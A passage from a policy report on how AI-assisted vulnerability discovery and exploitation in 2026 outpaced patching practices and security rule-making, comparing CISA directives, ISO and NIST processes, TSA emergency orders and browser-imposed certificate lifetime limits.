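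Better tools can also make up for a weaker model. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory and a place to run code. Aspen Digital cites the security researcher Niels Provos, who used a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce some of the findings of models like Mythos Preview. These Claude models are closed, but anyone could buy access to them. AISI gave open-weight models no such special help, so its tests may be a better measure of what a careless attacker can do than of what an expert with a good harness can do.

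### How long organisations take to install fixes

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop, although these flaws should be among any organisation's top priorities. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

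The 43-day median probably understates how long defenders take. It presumably covers only the vulnerabilities that organisations finished fixing, and they never finished fixing most of them.

Growing workloads may explain most of the decline. The median organisation had 11 KEV vulnerabilities to fix the year before, and Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the increase in critical vulnerabilities at roughly 50%, which would bring the median to 16 or 17. Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 or 17 are about four. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before while the number they had to fix grew.

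Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reaches a similar conclusion from more than a billion repair records and compares the situation to a treadmill that is speeding up. He works for Qualys, which supplied the records and sells software for managing vulnerabilities. The finding does not depend on AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Organisations were already falling behind before the 2026 patch wave, and nobody has yet published comparable figures for the autumn.

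| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first instruction in Argentina | Exploitation of a flaw | 90 minutes |
| Disclosure of a flaw that attackers use | First known exploitation | Under 1 day on average |
| Start of GLM-5.3's work on a Firefox version | Working exploit | 12 to 48 hours |
| Listing or detection of the most dangerous flaws | Directive 26-04's deadline for federal agencies | 3 days |
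| One Firefox release | The next | 7 days |
| Detection of a KEV vulnerability | Full fix, at the median | 43 days |

An organisation that takes 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers start using on the first day is exposed for about six weeks. CISA's three-day deadline removes most of that time, but only federal agencies have to meet it. On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The median organisation would have to patch dozens of times faster to follow that advice.

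### Flaws waiting for a fix

An organisation cannot install a fix until somebody has written one. Anthropic and its partners had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by 22 May 2026 and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital gives the later stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,587 |
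| Disclosed to the software's maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were probably days or weeks old, so the share would have risen later. But several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they did not have enough people to design the fixes. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and a model can produce reports much faster than volunteers can check them.

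Checking a report takes time even when the report is wrong. The Center for Internet Security links the backlog of reports to the closure of two programmes that paid people for finding flaws, one run by cURL and the other by the company HackerOne for open-source software in general.

Slower disclosure would give maintainers time but leave the flaws in place for longer, and an attacker with a similar model might find them independently. Fast disclosure can also help attackers, because they can learn from each published fix where to look, as the Firefox experiment showed.

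By the autumn, well-staffed projects were fixing large numbers of flaws, and the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update. This moves the bottleneck from writing fixes to installing them. Johnson reports that US policymakers were looking into outages that seemed to result partly from widespread patching of AI-found flaws. An administrator who has seen an update break an important system has good reason to spend time testing the next one before installing it.

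Defenders also need to know which flaws to fix first. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to newly published vulnerabilities, and many security tools rely on it. NIST fell far behind on this work in early 2024, and in April 2025 it stopped giving priority to most entries from before 2018. Any extra flaws that AI finds go into the same queue. Federal agencies now depend less on the database because CISA publishes most of the information that Directive 26-04 requires them to use.

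### Why smaller organisations lag

The largest technology companies employ teams to look for flaws and can update millions of machines centrally. Murphy and Stone contrast them with "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Small organisations are more likely to lack the money and staff for security, but not all trailing-edge organisations are small.

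According to British government figures, only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. The share that actually updated that quickly may have been lower, since some businesses may not have followed their policy. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

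Neglecting security could be a sensible business decision while attacks were expensive. A small manufacturer could reasonably assume that skilled criminals would spend their time on richer targets. It also did not bear the full cost of a break-in, because it rarely compensated customers whose data leaked. Murphy and Stone made this argument in 2025, and the events of autumn 2026 fit it well. The attacker's main cost was skilled labour, and agents that run for 90 minutes on a cheap model have removed much of that cost.

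The NCSC believes defenders still have a structural advantage, because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. A company with no security staff can make little use of that advantage. The agency's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Murphy and Stone expect many trailing-edge organisations to spend more on security only after an attack has seriously damaged them.

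## Whether security rules change too slowly for AI

A new security rule helps only if organisations are following it by the time attackers can do what it guards against. Combining the durations measured so far gives the time to spare, or margin:

margin = diffusion lag + attackers' delay − institutional lag to a working defence

Attackers' delay is the time criminals take to start using a comparable open-weight model after its release. The institutional lag has to include the time between a standard's publication and the defence being in place.

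With a margin of −60 days, attackers have the new ability for 60 days before the rules require anyone to protect against it. This measures exposure rather than damage, because some organisations will have acted early and attackers will never target many of the others.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the most capable closed models. Most organisations can't use those models and have to wait for fixes from those that can.

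### The margin in 2026

CISA's Directive 26-04 was the first binding order on repair deadlines after the Mythos announcement, and its dates are known exactly. The release date of the comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is less certain. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released its weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, so they came out on about 28 August.

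| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 10 June | 64 | CISA issues Directive 26-04 |
| About 28 August | 143 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| September | 147 to 176 | AI-assisted attacks begin the "marked rise" that the NCSC later reports |
| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro becomes downloadable |
| 7 December | 244 | The directive's repair deadlines take effect |

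If the rise in attacks marks the point when criminals began using models like GLM-5.3, attackers' delay was between 4 and 33 days. The margin was therefore between 143 + 4 − 244 = −97 days and 143 + 33 − 244 = −68 days, meaning the rule came into force two to three months late. The delay is the least certain number in this calculation because some attackers were using older models or resold access to closed ones.

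How late the rule was also depends on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues group the two models together on building complete exploits, and wrote in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived". The match is weaker on longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models. Mythos Preview had completed 29% of its runs on an Irregular benchmark that Epoch AI describes. GLM-5.3 completed 23% of its scenarios under easier scoring, which required only one success in several tries. The two sets of scenarios may differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

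Readers who think GLM-5.3 falls short can use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, which gives a margin between −29 and 0 days if the attackers' delay stays the same.

Other estimates of the diffusion lag are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This four-month lag agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months. Even with a seven-month lag, the margin is between −27 days and 2 days.

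CISA published the directive 79 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so it was written quickly enough, but the 180-day transition period used up that lead. A 90-day period would have given a margin of between −7 and 22 days, although agencies might not have been ready.

Missing the window had a smaller practical effect than the margin suggests. If agencies kept to CISA's old 14-day deadline until December, each of the most dangerous exploited flaws stayed open for up to 11 days longer than it would have under the new three-day deadline. CISA could also set a shorter deadline for a particular flaw, as it did for a PHP flaw in October.

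This applies only to federal agencies and some of their suppliers. Most companies have no deadline for patching faster, so the margin has no end point for them.

### Three-year standards and five-year reviews

ISO and IEC now allow 36 months for a standard to reach the approval stage. A committee that started work on 7 April 2026 and took exactly 36 months to publish would release its standard in April 2029. If organisations then had three years to adopt it, as they did with the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the last of them would comply in April 2032.

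A five-year review cycle adds a wait before work on revising a rule starts. If a threat appears just after a review, the next required review is 60 months away. The average wait is 30 months, assuming threats arise evenly over time and nobody calls an early review. The table uses the GLM-5.3 dates throughout.

| Rule and end point | Institutional lag, in months | Margin, in months |
|---|---|---|
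| Directive 26-04, to compliance | 8 | −3 to −2 |
| Five-year review, average wait before it starts | 30 | −25 to −24 |
| 36-month standard, to publication | 36 | −31 to −30 |
| Five-year review, longest wait before it starts | 60 | −55 to −54 |
| Average wait plus a 36-month revision, to publication | 66 | −61 to −60 |
| 36-month standard with a three-year transition, to compliance | 72 | −67 to −66 |

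The disputes about measuring the diffusion lag matter mainly for CISA's directive, because a difference of two or three months can decide whether it was late at all. The standard would still be about two years late even if open-weight models took twice as long to catch up.

AI hacking ability also keeps advancing while a slow committee works on a standard. In December, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber range and reported "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". If downloadable models trail the frontier by five months, attackers in April 2029 could download models as capable as the frontier models of about November 2028.

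AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for task length are 4.7 and 8 months. If growth continued at these rates for 36 months, tasks would become about 200 times longer (2^(36/4.7)) or about 23 times longer (2^(36/8)). Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, so the equivalent after 36 months would be tasks that take an expert about 54 hours or about 6 hours.

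Nobody should write a standard around either number. AISI says its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and there are good reasons to believe it:

- Small errors in the doubling time become huge. Leaving out one model moves AISI's faster estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which gives a 440-fold or a 147-fold increase over three years.
- The faster estimate rests on little more than a year of data, from late 2024 to February 2026. Projecting it over 36 months means forecasting for more than twice as long as anyone has been measuring.
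- AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it has no way of checking a claim about 54-hour tasks.

The slower projection has arguably failed already. In it, AI takes about three years to go from 16-minute tasks to six-hour tasks, but Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking even when it was new, which exaggerates the jump, but not by enough to make the projection right.

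### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the pacing problem. A standard reference is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant argues that law falls behind because many legal frameworks are based on the assumption that technology stands still, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them are becoming slower.

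Security rules contain many examples of the first cause, such as a fixed one-month limit for installing a critical fix. The evidence for the second cause is mixed. The European Commission takes longer to request a standard than it did before 2012, but ISO has just put a stricter limit on its projects, and CISA needed only 64 days in 2026.

Acting earlier is hard because of what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change its course easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing course is slow and expensive.

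GLM-5.3 is an example on a short timescale. For two weeks in August, Z.ai could still have withheld the weights, and its vetted security partners were the only outsiders helping to evaluate the model. Most of the public evidence came afterwards, when nobody could withdraw the model. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues followed on 29 September. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks ran until late October, and AsiaOne reported Irregular's results that month.

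Changing a security rule is most clearly expensive in cryptography, where some devices have an algorithm fixed in a chip. Changing a patching deadline is much less expensive. CISA did it for a whole government with one document, and agencies had to reorganise their work but not replace their computers.

One specific reason to think security rules change too slowly comes from Epoch AI, which argued in June that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would need to patch vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Open-weight models have since acquired many of those abilities. In the latest figures, which predate that change, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to use. The security standard for card-payment businesses allows them a month to fix a critical flaw.

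### What the older rules still prevent

Rules that change more slowly than technology are not necessarily flawed. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, describes four legal problems that a new technology can create: it may call for a special rule, leave people unsure how a rule applies, make a rule cover too much or too little, or make a rule obsolete. If none of these has happened, the rules do not need to change. For example, a law against breaking into computers works just as well when the intruder uses an AI agent.

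The NCSC's evidence from autumn 2026 supports this view for security advice. The agency found that good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Martin reports that the agency thinks attackers' use of AI leaves organisations that neglect the basics less margin for error, but does not think AI is making established practices obsolete.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC similarly considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In November the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses, and called for urgent investment (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). If underinvestment is the main problem, updating a standard would do little to protect companies that never followed the previous edition.

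This evidence calls for caution because an agency learns mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, and a break-in through an unknown flaw is harder to notice than one through an old flaw. The evidence also dates from before open-weight models had much time to spread. A week later, after AISI had published its new range results, the NCSC wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*).

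Frequent change also has drawbacks. Each revision requires new procedures, contracts, software settings and training, and this work often falls to the same people who install fixes. They also make mistakes. Tenable misread the deadlines in Directive 26-04, and a small agency with no specialist could do the same.

Shorter deadlines can also be impossible to meet if no fix exists yet. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, CISA expects agencies to install the specific patch by default, and tells them to get in touch about special cases where that would be severely difficult. Each such case takes time for both CISA and the agency.

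Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited AI's effect on both the number of vulnerabilities and the time available to fix them. Both are putting more pressure on staff. A shorter deadline addresses the lack of time but makes the number of vulnerabilities harder to manage, unless the rule also lets staff postpone less urgent work. CISA's directive allows this, which is probably its best feature.

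### Durable principles and time-sensitive numbers

The two sides disagree largely because they are talking about "rules" in general. The NCSC's evidence is about principles, such as keeping systems off the internet when they don't need to be there, while Epoch AI's warning is about how quickly people apply fixes. Both can be right, because one document often contains both kinds of provision.

A simple test is whether a provision would have to change if attackers became ten times faster. A requirement to install critical fixes within a month would have to change, because that deadline is, or should be, based on an estimate of attackers' speed, while a requirement to know which systems outsiders can reach would stay the same.

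CISA's Directive 26-04 includes duties to identify and tag every publicly exposed system and, in certain cases, to check whether an intruder got in before the system was patched. Those duties would have made sense twenty years ago and will probably still make sense in twenty years. The three-day deadline might not last nearly as long, since the NCSC was already advising organisations to patch within hours before the deadline took effect.

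| Subject | Durable principle | Time-sensitive number | What the number assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching deadlines | Fix the most dangerous flaws first | PCI DSS: one month for critical flaws | Attackers need weeks to build and use an exploit |
| Disclosure periods | Let the maker fix a flaw before publishing it | Google's Project Zero: normally 90 days | Nobody else is likely to find the flaw first |
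| Key sizes | Encryption should outlast the need for secrecy | NIST's 2024 draft: 2,048-bit RSA acceptable until the end of 2030 | No practical attack appears before then |
| Review intervals | Reconsider a rule when the evidence changes | ISO: a review every five years, until May 2027 | Little of importance changes between reviews |

The time limits in security rules do not all need to change in the same direction. A shorter disclosure period would leave attackers less time to find a flaw independently, but also leave overstretched maintainers less time to fix it. AI has made the 90-day disclosure period harder to justify, but it is not obvious what should replace it.

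A standard that omits repair deadlines leaves each organisation to set its own. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a certified organisation may do this in an internal policy that it hasn't reviewed for years. A deadline in a public standard is at least easy to find and criticise.

Not every principle is durable, either. Regular password changes were a flawed idea, though they sounded like a durable principle, and adjusting the usual 90-day interval would not have fixed the problem. Calling a principle durable is therefore a judgement about how a defence works, and someone still has to check that judgement occasionally.

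### Who can act within the diffusion window

In the 2026 case, rule-makers had 143 days between the Mythos announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and perhaps a few more weeks before attacks increased. The next table compares that period with how long the 2026 responses took and how long slower procedures usually take.

| Rule-maker and product | To publication | To the main deadline | Inside 143 days? |
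|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, revised vulnerability guidance | 24 days | None | Yes, but nobody has to follow it |
| CISA, order to fix a particular exploited flaw | Not comparable | 2 days for the PHP flaws | Yes, one flaw at a time |
| CISA, Directive 26-04 | 64 days | 244 days | Publication only |
| FedRAMP, rules for cloud services | 70 days | 244 days | Publication only |
| ECB, letter to large banks | 91 days | 207 days, for plans | Publication only |
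| PCI Council, ban on early TLS | 6 months | 44 months | No |
| NIST, new version of a publication | About 2 years | Often a year later | No |
| ISO/IEC, revised standard | About 2.7 years | Up to 3 years later for ISO/IEC 27001 | No |
| US regulation | About 4 years | At least 30 days later | No |
| EU harmonised standard | 6.1 years | Depends on the law it supports | No |

Bodies that already have the power to give orders or advice can publish within the window. Those that need agreement from outsiders mostly can't, although NIST once added material to its SP 800-53 catalogue in 82 days when an executive order required it. Almost nobody gets a new general rule into force in time, except companies that control their own products, such as Mozilla.

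Updating a document late may do little harm if it consists mostly of principles. SP 800-53 changes slowly, but it worked reasonably well alongside a fast order from CISA, because CISA could shorten the time allowed for repairs without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

PCI DSS has no such division of labour. Its one-month patching limit is in the standard itself, which the Council has taken years to rewrite in the past. Shops can patch faster than the standard requires, and the larger ones probably do. But a small shop that treats the standard as a complete list of its duties would still allow itself a month to patch, even when a downloadable model could turn a published fix into an exploit in two days.

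## Ways to revise security rules faster

The transition period made Directive 26-04 late, while at ISO committees and EU institutions most of the delay comes before publication. Speeding up one stage may therefore not shorten the longest delay. Rule-makers have already tried several methods, and for most of them the available dates show how much time they saved and at which stage.

### Live lists

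An agency can write a rule once and have it refer to a list that the agency updates as needed. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the November 2021 directive behind the KEV catalog, required agencies to fix whatever vulnerabilities CISA listed. CISA adds a vulnerability if it has an official identification number and a clear remedy, such as an update, and if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of learning of such evidence.

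A live list eliminates almost all drafting and approval and most of the transition period. In 2021, agencies had 60 days to set up procedures for handling the catalog, and they could reuse them for every later addition. The directive stayed in force for 55 months before CISA replaced it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), a study of vulnerability timelines, reports that the catalog started with 287 vulnerabilities, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports more than 1,500 by February 2026. CISA therefore imposed more than 1,200 new repair duties without amending the directive.

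CISA now adds about one flaw a day to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between January and 27 November, against 224 in 2025. In the first four days of October, CISA added one flaw in the email filter FortiMail, two in the customer-support program Zammad and one in NetScaler, which manages network traffic. Security NEXT's *米当局、脆弱性4件を「悪用脆弱性リスト」に追加* (2026) reports that agencies had three days to deal with each one. Three-day deadlines became routine two months later, under Directive 26-04.

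CISA still cannot add a flaw to the catalog until somebody notices an attack that uses it. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that looks for early warnings on social media. The paper lists eight flaws that the system detected before CISA listed them in spring 2026, with leads of 0.4 to 13.4 days and a median of under two days. The list includes only cases in which the system was faster, so it does not show how often CISA would have been first. CISA also has a reason to wait, since it lists a flaw only once it considers the evidence accurate.

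Even a perfect list would often come too late to help the first victims, because attackers start so soon after a vulnerability is disclosed. In 2021 CISA estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. They began using 42% of those on the day of disclosure and half within two days.

CISA could list flaws before anyone exploits them, but it is hard to predict which ones attackers will choose. EPSS, a widely used scoring system, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw. *Certifying Ghosts* found that 42% of the flaws exploited within a day had an EPSS score below 10%. Severity ratings did not help much either, since the median time to exploitation in 2024–2026 was between 3 and 11 days in every severity band. Directive 26-04 instead covers some unexploited flaws based on exposure and impact.

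There is reasonable evidence that the catalog makes organisations act faster. *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*, from The Record, reports the results of a scan of more than a million organisations by the security company Bitsight. The median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was in the catalog and 621 days if it was not. Both figures are much longer than Verizon's 43 days, presumably because Verizon's data came from organisations that already used vulnerability management software. The comparison exaggerates the catalog's effect, because flaws that attackers are using get more attention anyway.

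Comparing organisations that faced the same flaws is more informative. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. About 40% of the others met them, which implies that roughly 65% of agencies did. Agencies may differ from companies in other ways, but the gap suggests that being required to meet the deadlines mattered, even though, according to SecurityWeek, CISA did not penalise agencies that missed them.

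The main objection to a live list is that the agency running it can keep adding duties without consulting anyone. CISA does not grant waivers, so an agency that cannot fix a listed flaw in time has to take the affected system off its network. CISA responds that its criteria are public and narrow, and it removes an entry if the update causes a worse problem than the flaw. These safeguards seem good enough for software updates, where each duty is specific and based on evidence of a real attack. They would be less convincing for a list of approved technologies, where a new entry could force companies to buy different equipment.

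A second problem is that other countries depend on the same catalog. *Certifying Ghosts* found that 99.8% of the exploited flaws in the EU's vulnerability database were also in CISA's catalog. If CISA became slower or lost more staff, the EU database might not be much of a backup.

### Small releases of a large standard

NIST can now change part of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, without waiting for a full revision. It can publish a few changes as a numbered release, as software companies do. This shortens drafting and public comment, because reviewers have only a few paragraphs to read.

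NIST (2023) issued the first of these patch releases, 5.1.1, on 7 November 2023. It added one control and three control enhancements (optional extensions of a control) in response to recent vulnerabilities in the systems that manage users' identities and access. NIST took comments for two weeks in October and published the release at most 37 days after the comment period opened. Victoria Yan Pillitteri of NIST told Federal News Network that the agency had historically spent a long time drafting and then taken comments for 30, 60 or 90 days.

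Release 5.2.0, the August 2025 update that an executive order required, has a clearer starting point. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page the agency keeps updating, gives the later dates.

| Stage of Release 5.2.0 | Dates in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, from the executive order | 6 June to 22 July | 46 |
| Public comment | 22 July to 5 August | 14 |
| Final changes | 5 August to 27 August | 22 |
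| Total | | 82 |

NIST finished six days before the 2 September deadline that MeriTalk reports. The deadline probably helped, as Congress's deadlines seem to have at OSHA.

NIST also plans to take comments on minor changes every February and August and publish any changes in May and November. Major releases can follow every two years. Someone who proposed a change just after the February comment period closed would wait about nine months, until November. That is slower than the expedited releases but much faster than waiting for the next revision.

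NIST may have found it easier to finish Release 5.2.0 in 82 days because the release required so little of agencies. It added one control and two enhancements but did not change the baselines, the default sets of controls agencies start from when they protect a system. Agencies use the additions only if they choose to. A release that added a costly control to every baseline would probably attract more opposition and need a longer comment period.

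Two weeks may also be too short for small organisations to notice a proposal and respond. But a longer period does not guarantee better review. Organisations relied on NIST's flawed SP 800-90 for seven years. If a small release contains a mistake, NIST can correct it in the next one. This works only if NIST keeps publishing them, and releases 5.1.1 and 5.2.0 were 21 months apart.

### Emergency orders

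Some US agencies can impose rules first and consult afterwards. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport checks, also regulates pipeline security. By law, it may issue a security directive without notice or public comment if its head decides that transport security requires immediate action. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it.

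TSA used this power after the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline. Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) gives the sequence:

| Date | Event | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2021 | Ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline | 0 |
| 27 May 2021 | First directive, on reporting and responsibilities | 19 |
| 19 July 2021 | Second directive, on technical protections | 72 |
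| 17 December 2021 | TSA changes the second directive's patching deadlines | 223 |
| 21 July 2022 | TSA rewrites the second directive | 439 |

The first directive caused relatively little trouble. It required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator available at all hours, and assess their own weaknesses. When TSA first renewed the directive, its only substantive change was to extend the deadline for reporting an incident from 12 hours to 24. During 2021 it also imposed the same measures on high-risk railways, airports and airlines.

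Pipeline operators had a reporting duty 19 days after the attack, while the broader CIRCIA reporting rule was still unpublished in November 2026.

The second directive went much worse. It prescribed specific protections, and trade associations complained that TSA had not consulted operators enough and had ignored differences between their systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). TSA received more than 380 requests to use alternative measures, and SecurityWeek reports that they overwhelmed its cybersecurity team. One rule required companies to reset the passwords on all their industrial systems within a fairly short time, which SecurityWeek notes is far harder on equipment that controls machinery than on office computers.

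TSA's 2022 rewrite replaced the list of measures with four required results. Operators had to keep industrial systems running safely if office systems were compromised, control access to critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and install patches promptly according to risk. Each operator proposed its own measures and schedule in a plan that TSA had to approve.

TSA took more than 14 months after the attack to reach this version, which is still faster than the 52 months it took to get an approved supply-chain standard for the power grid. Operators also had some protection in the meantime, but part of the first year was spent on rules that many of them could not follow. The two directives suggest that an agency can safely skip consultation for simple duties, such as reporting an attack, but needs operators' advice before it prescribes changes to their equipment.

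Publishing rules quickly also does not ensure that operators follow them. The department's inspector general found that TSA had no formal system for tracking whether operators were carrying out the directives, according to HSToday. The inspector general recommended creating one and issuing a permanent rule. The second series of directives was still mandatory around January 2026, according to a Federal Register notice, four and a half years after TSA issued the first directive in that series as an emergency measure.

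### Firms that control access to a market

A browser maker can change security practice across the web by making its browser refuse to connect to websites that don't meet its conditions. The clearest example is TLS certificates, digital documents that let a browser check that it has reached the real website. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and the maker of each browser or operating system decides which authorities and certificates to trust.

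A certificate can become unsafe to trust before it expires, for instance if the domain changes hands or somebody steals the website's secret key. The authority can revoke it, but browsers do not check revocations reliably. A shorter lifetime limits the damage even if nobody notices the problem. It also helps with replacing cryptographic algorithms. Under the limit that applied until March 2026, certificates that used a broken algorithm could remain in service for up to 398 days after authorities stopped issuing them. A 47-day limit reduces that to at most 47 days.

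Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Ballot SC22* (2019) proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398. All seven browser makers that voted supported it, but the authorities voted against it 20 to 11, according to *On public TLS certificates lifetime* (2020). The authorities had consulted their customers and received thousands of comments. DigiCert (2020), one of those authorities, says most opposed the change because it meant more work for the customers' IT staff.

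Apple then imposed the limit by itself, announcing in February 2020 that its software would reject longer certificates issued from 1 September. Wilson (2020), writing for Apple, confirmed the change on a public mailing list in March. Authorities could hardly sell certificates that did not work on iPhones. *Certificate Lifetimes Reduced to One Year* (Goodwin, 2020) records that the Forum formally adopted the same limit on 16 July. The previously rejected limit thus took effect a little over six months after Apple announced it. Certificates issued before September could still last up to 825 days, so some could remain valid until December 2022.

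The CA/Browser Forum began discussing the next cut to the limit on certificate lifetimes in October 2024 and voted on it the following April. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 certificate authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voting yes. The limit falls in stages, according to *47-day certificates*.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
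|---|---|
| 1 September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The full change will take almost four years from the vote, but it will make later revisions faster because websites will have to automate their certificate renewals. A site that replaces its certificate every month can change algorithms as part of the same routine.

The extra work falls mainly on organisations that still renew certificates by hand. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that Apple's Clint Wilson, who wrote the ballot, said automated systems commonly renew after two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime, or around day 30 for a 47-day certificate. That means about twelve renewals a year instead of one or two. HARICA, a certificate authority run by Greek universities, voted for the ballot but argued that a 100-day limit would give enough protection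 with less strain. It questioned whether the further cut to 47 days was worth the complexity. The ballot's supporters can reply that the rules already require authorities to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so websites should be able to replace them at short notice anyway.

It is less clear who holds the browser makers to account. Ristić, in *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days*, says certificate authorities had no choice in 2020 because Apple was so dominant. The Forum's vote could not stop Apple, and the unanimous vote in 2025 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, since every certificate authority knew Apple had gone ahead the last time they refused. Website owners do most of the extra work but have no vote. Competition regulators can investigate a dominant company, but they would examine whether Apple had harmed its rivals or customers, not whether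 47 days is the right limit.

Publicity provides some control over browser makers. The Forum publishes its ballots and reasons, and after Apple's announcement in 2020 Mozilla asked its community whether to adopt the same limit. Apple's users can also switch to another product, though hardly anyone chooses a phone for its certificate policy. A better reason to trust browser makers here is that they wanted stricter security and could not easily profit from the change. That reason would no longer hold if a company used the same power to favour its own products, or refused to tighten a rule that did its users no visible harm.

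### Expiry and review dates

Rule-makers often leave an outdated rule in place because nobody has to decide whether to keep it, and an expiry date forces that decision. TSA's pipeline directives lasted a year, and the agency rewrote the second one in the week before it expired. It did so because industry had complained, but the expiry date meant it could not postpone its response indefinitely.

Expiry dates can also become a formality. When the board of senior officials approved the rewritten directive in August 2022, it let TSA extend the directive without another ratification, provided that TSA changed only the date and recorded why the extension was needed. This saved work but gave TSA an incentive to leave the text alone, because even a small improvement would need the board's approval. The board still ratified renewals of both series in June and August 2024, according to the Department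 of Homeland Security.

Review dates carry less risk because the rule stays in force if the review is late, but they also put less pressure on the rule-maker. CISA's 2021 directive provided for review only "as necessary". Directive 26-04 sets an annual review, and CISA intends to update the accompanying guidance on a rolling basis, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. ISO, by contrast, is moving toward less frequent review with its 12-year confirmations.

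The strongest objection to automatic expiry is that a missed deadline or a political dispute could end protection. A rule-maker can avoid this by letting only the time-sensitive numbers expire. For example, a card-payment standard could permanently keep the duty to fix critical flaws but require the PCI Council to confirm or shorten the one-month limit every year. If the Council did nothing, a stricter default could take effect.

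The certificate rules already come close to this. Their first version set a maximum lifetime of 60 months and announced a later cut to 39, and the 2025 ballot schedules three cuts in advance. The Forum can still change course before each one. Companies know what to prepare for, and anyone who wants to keep the old limit has to persuade the Forum to act. This works for predictable trends. The Forum could not have anticipated the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 when it wrote the 2025 schedule, though the shorter certificates will make it easier to respond to them.

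### Machine-readable rules and early drafts

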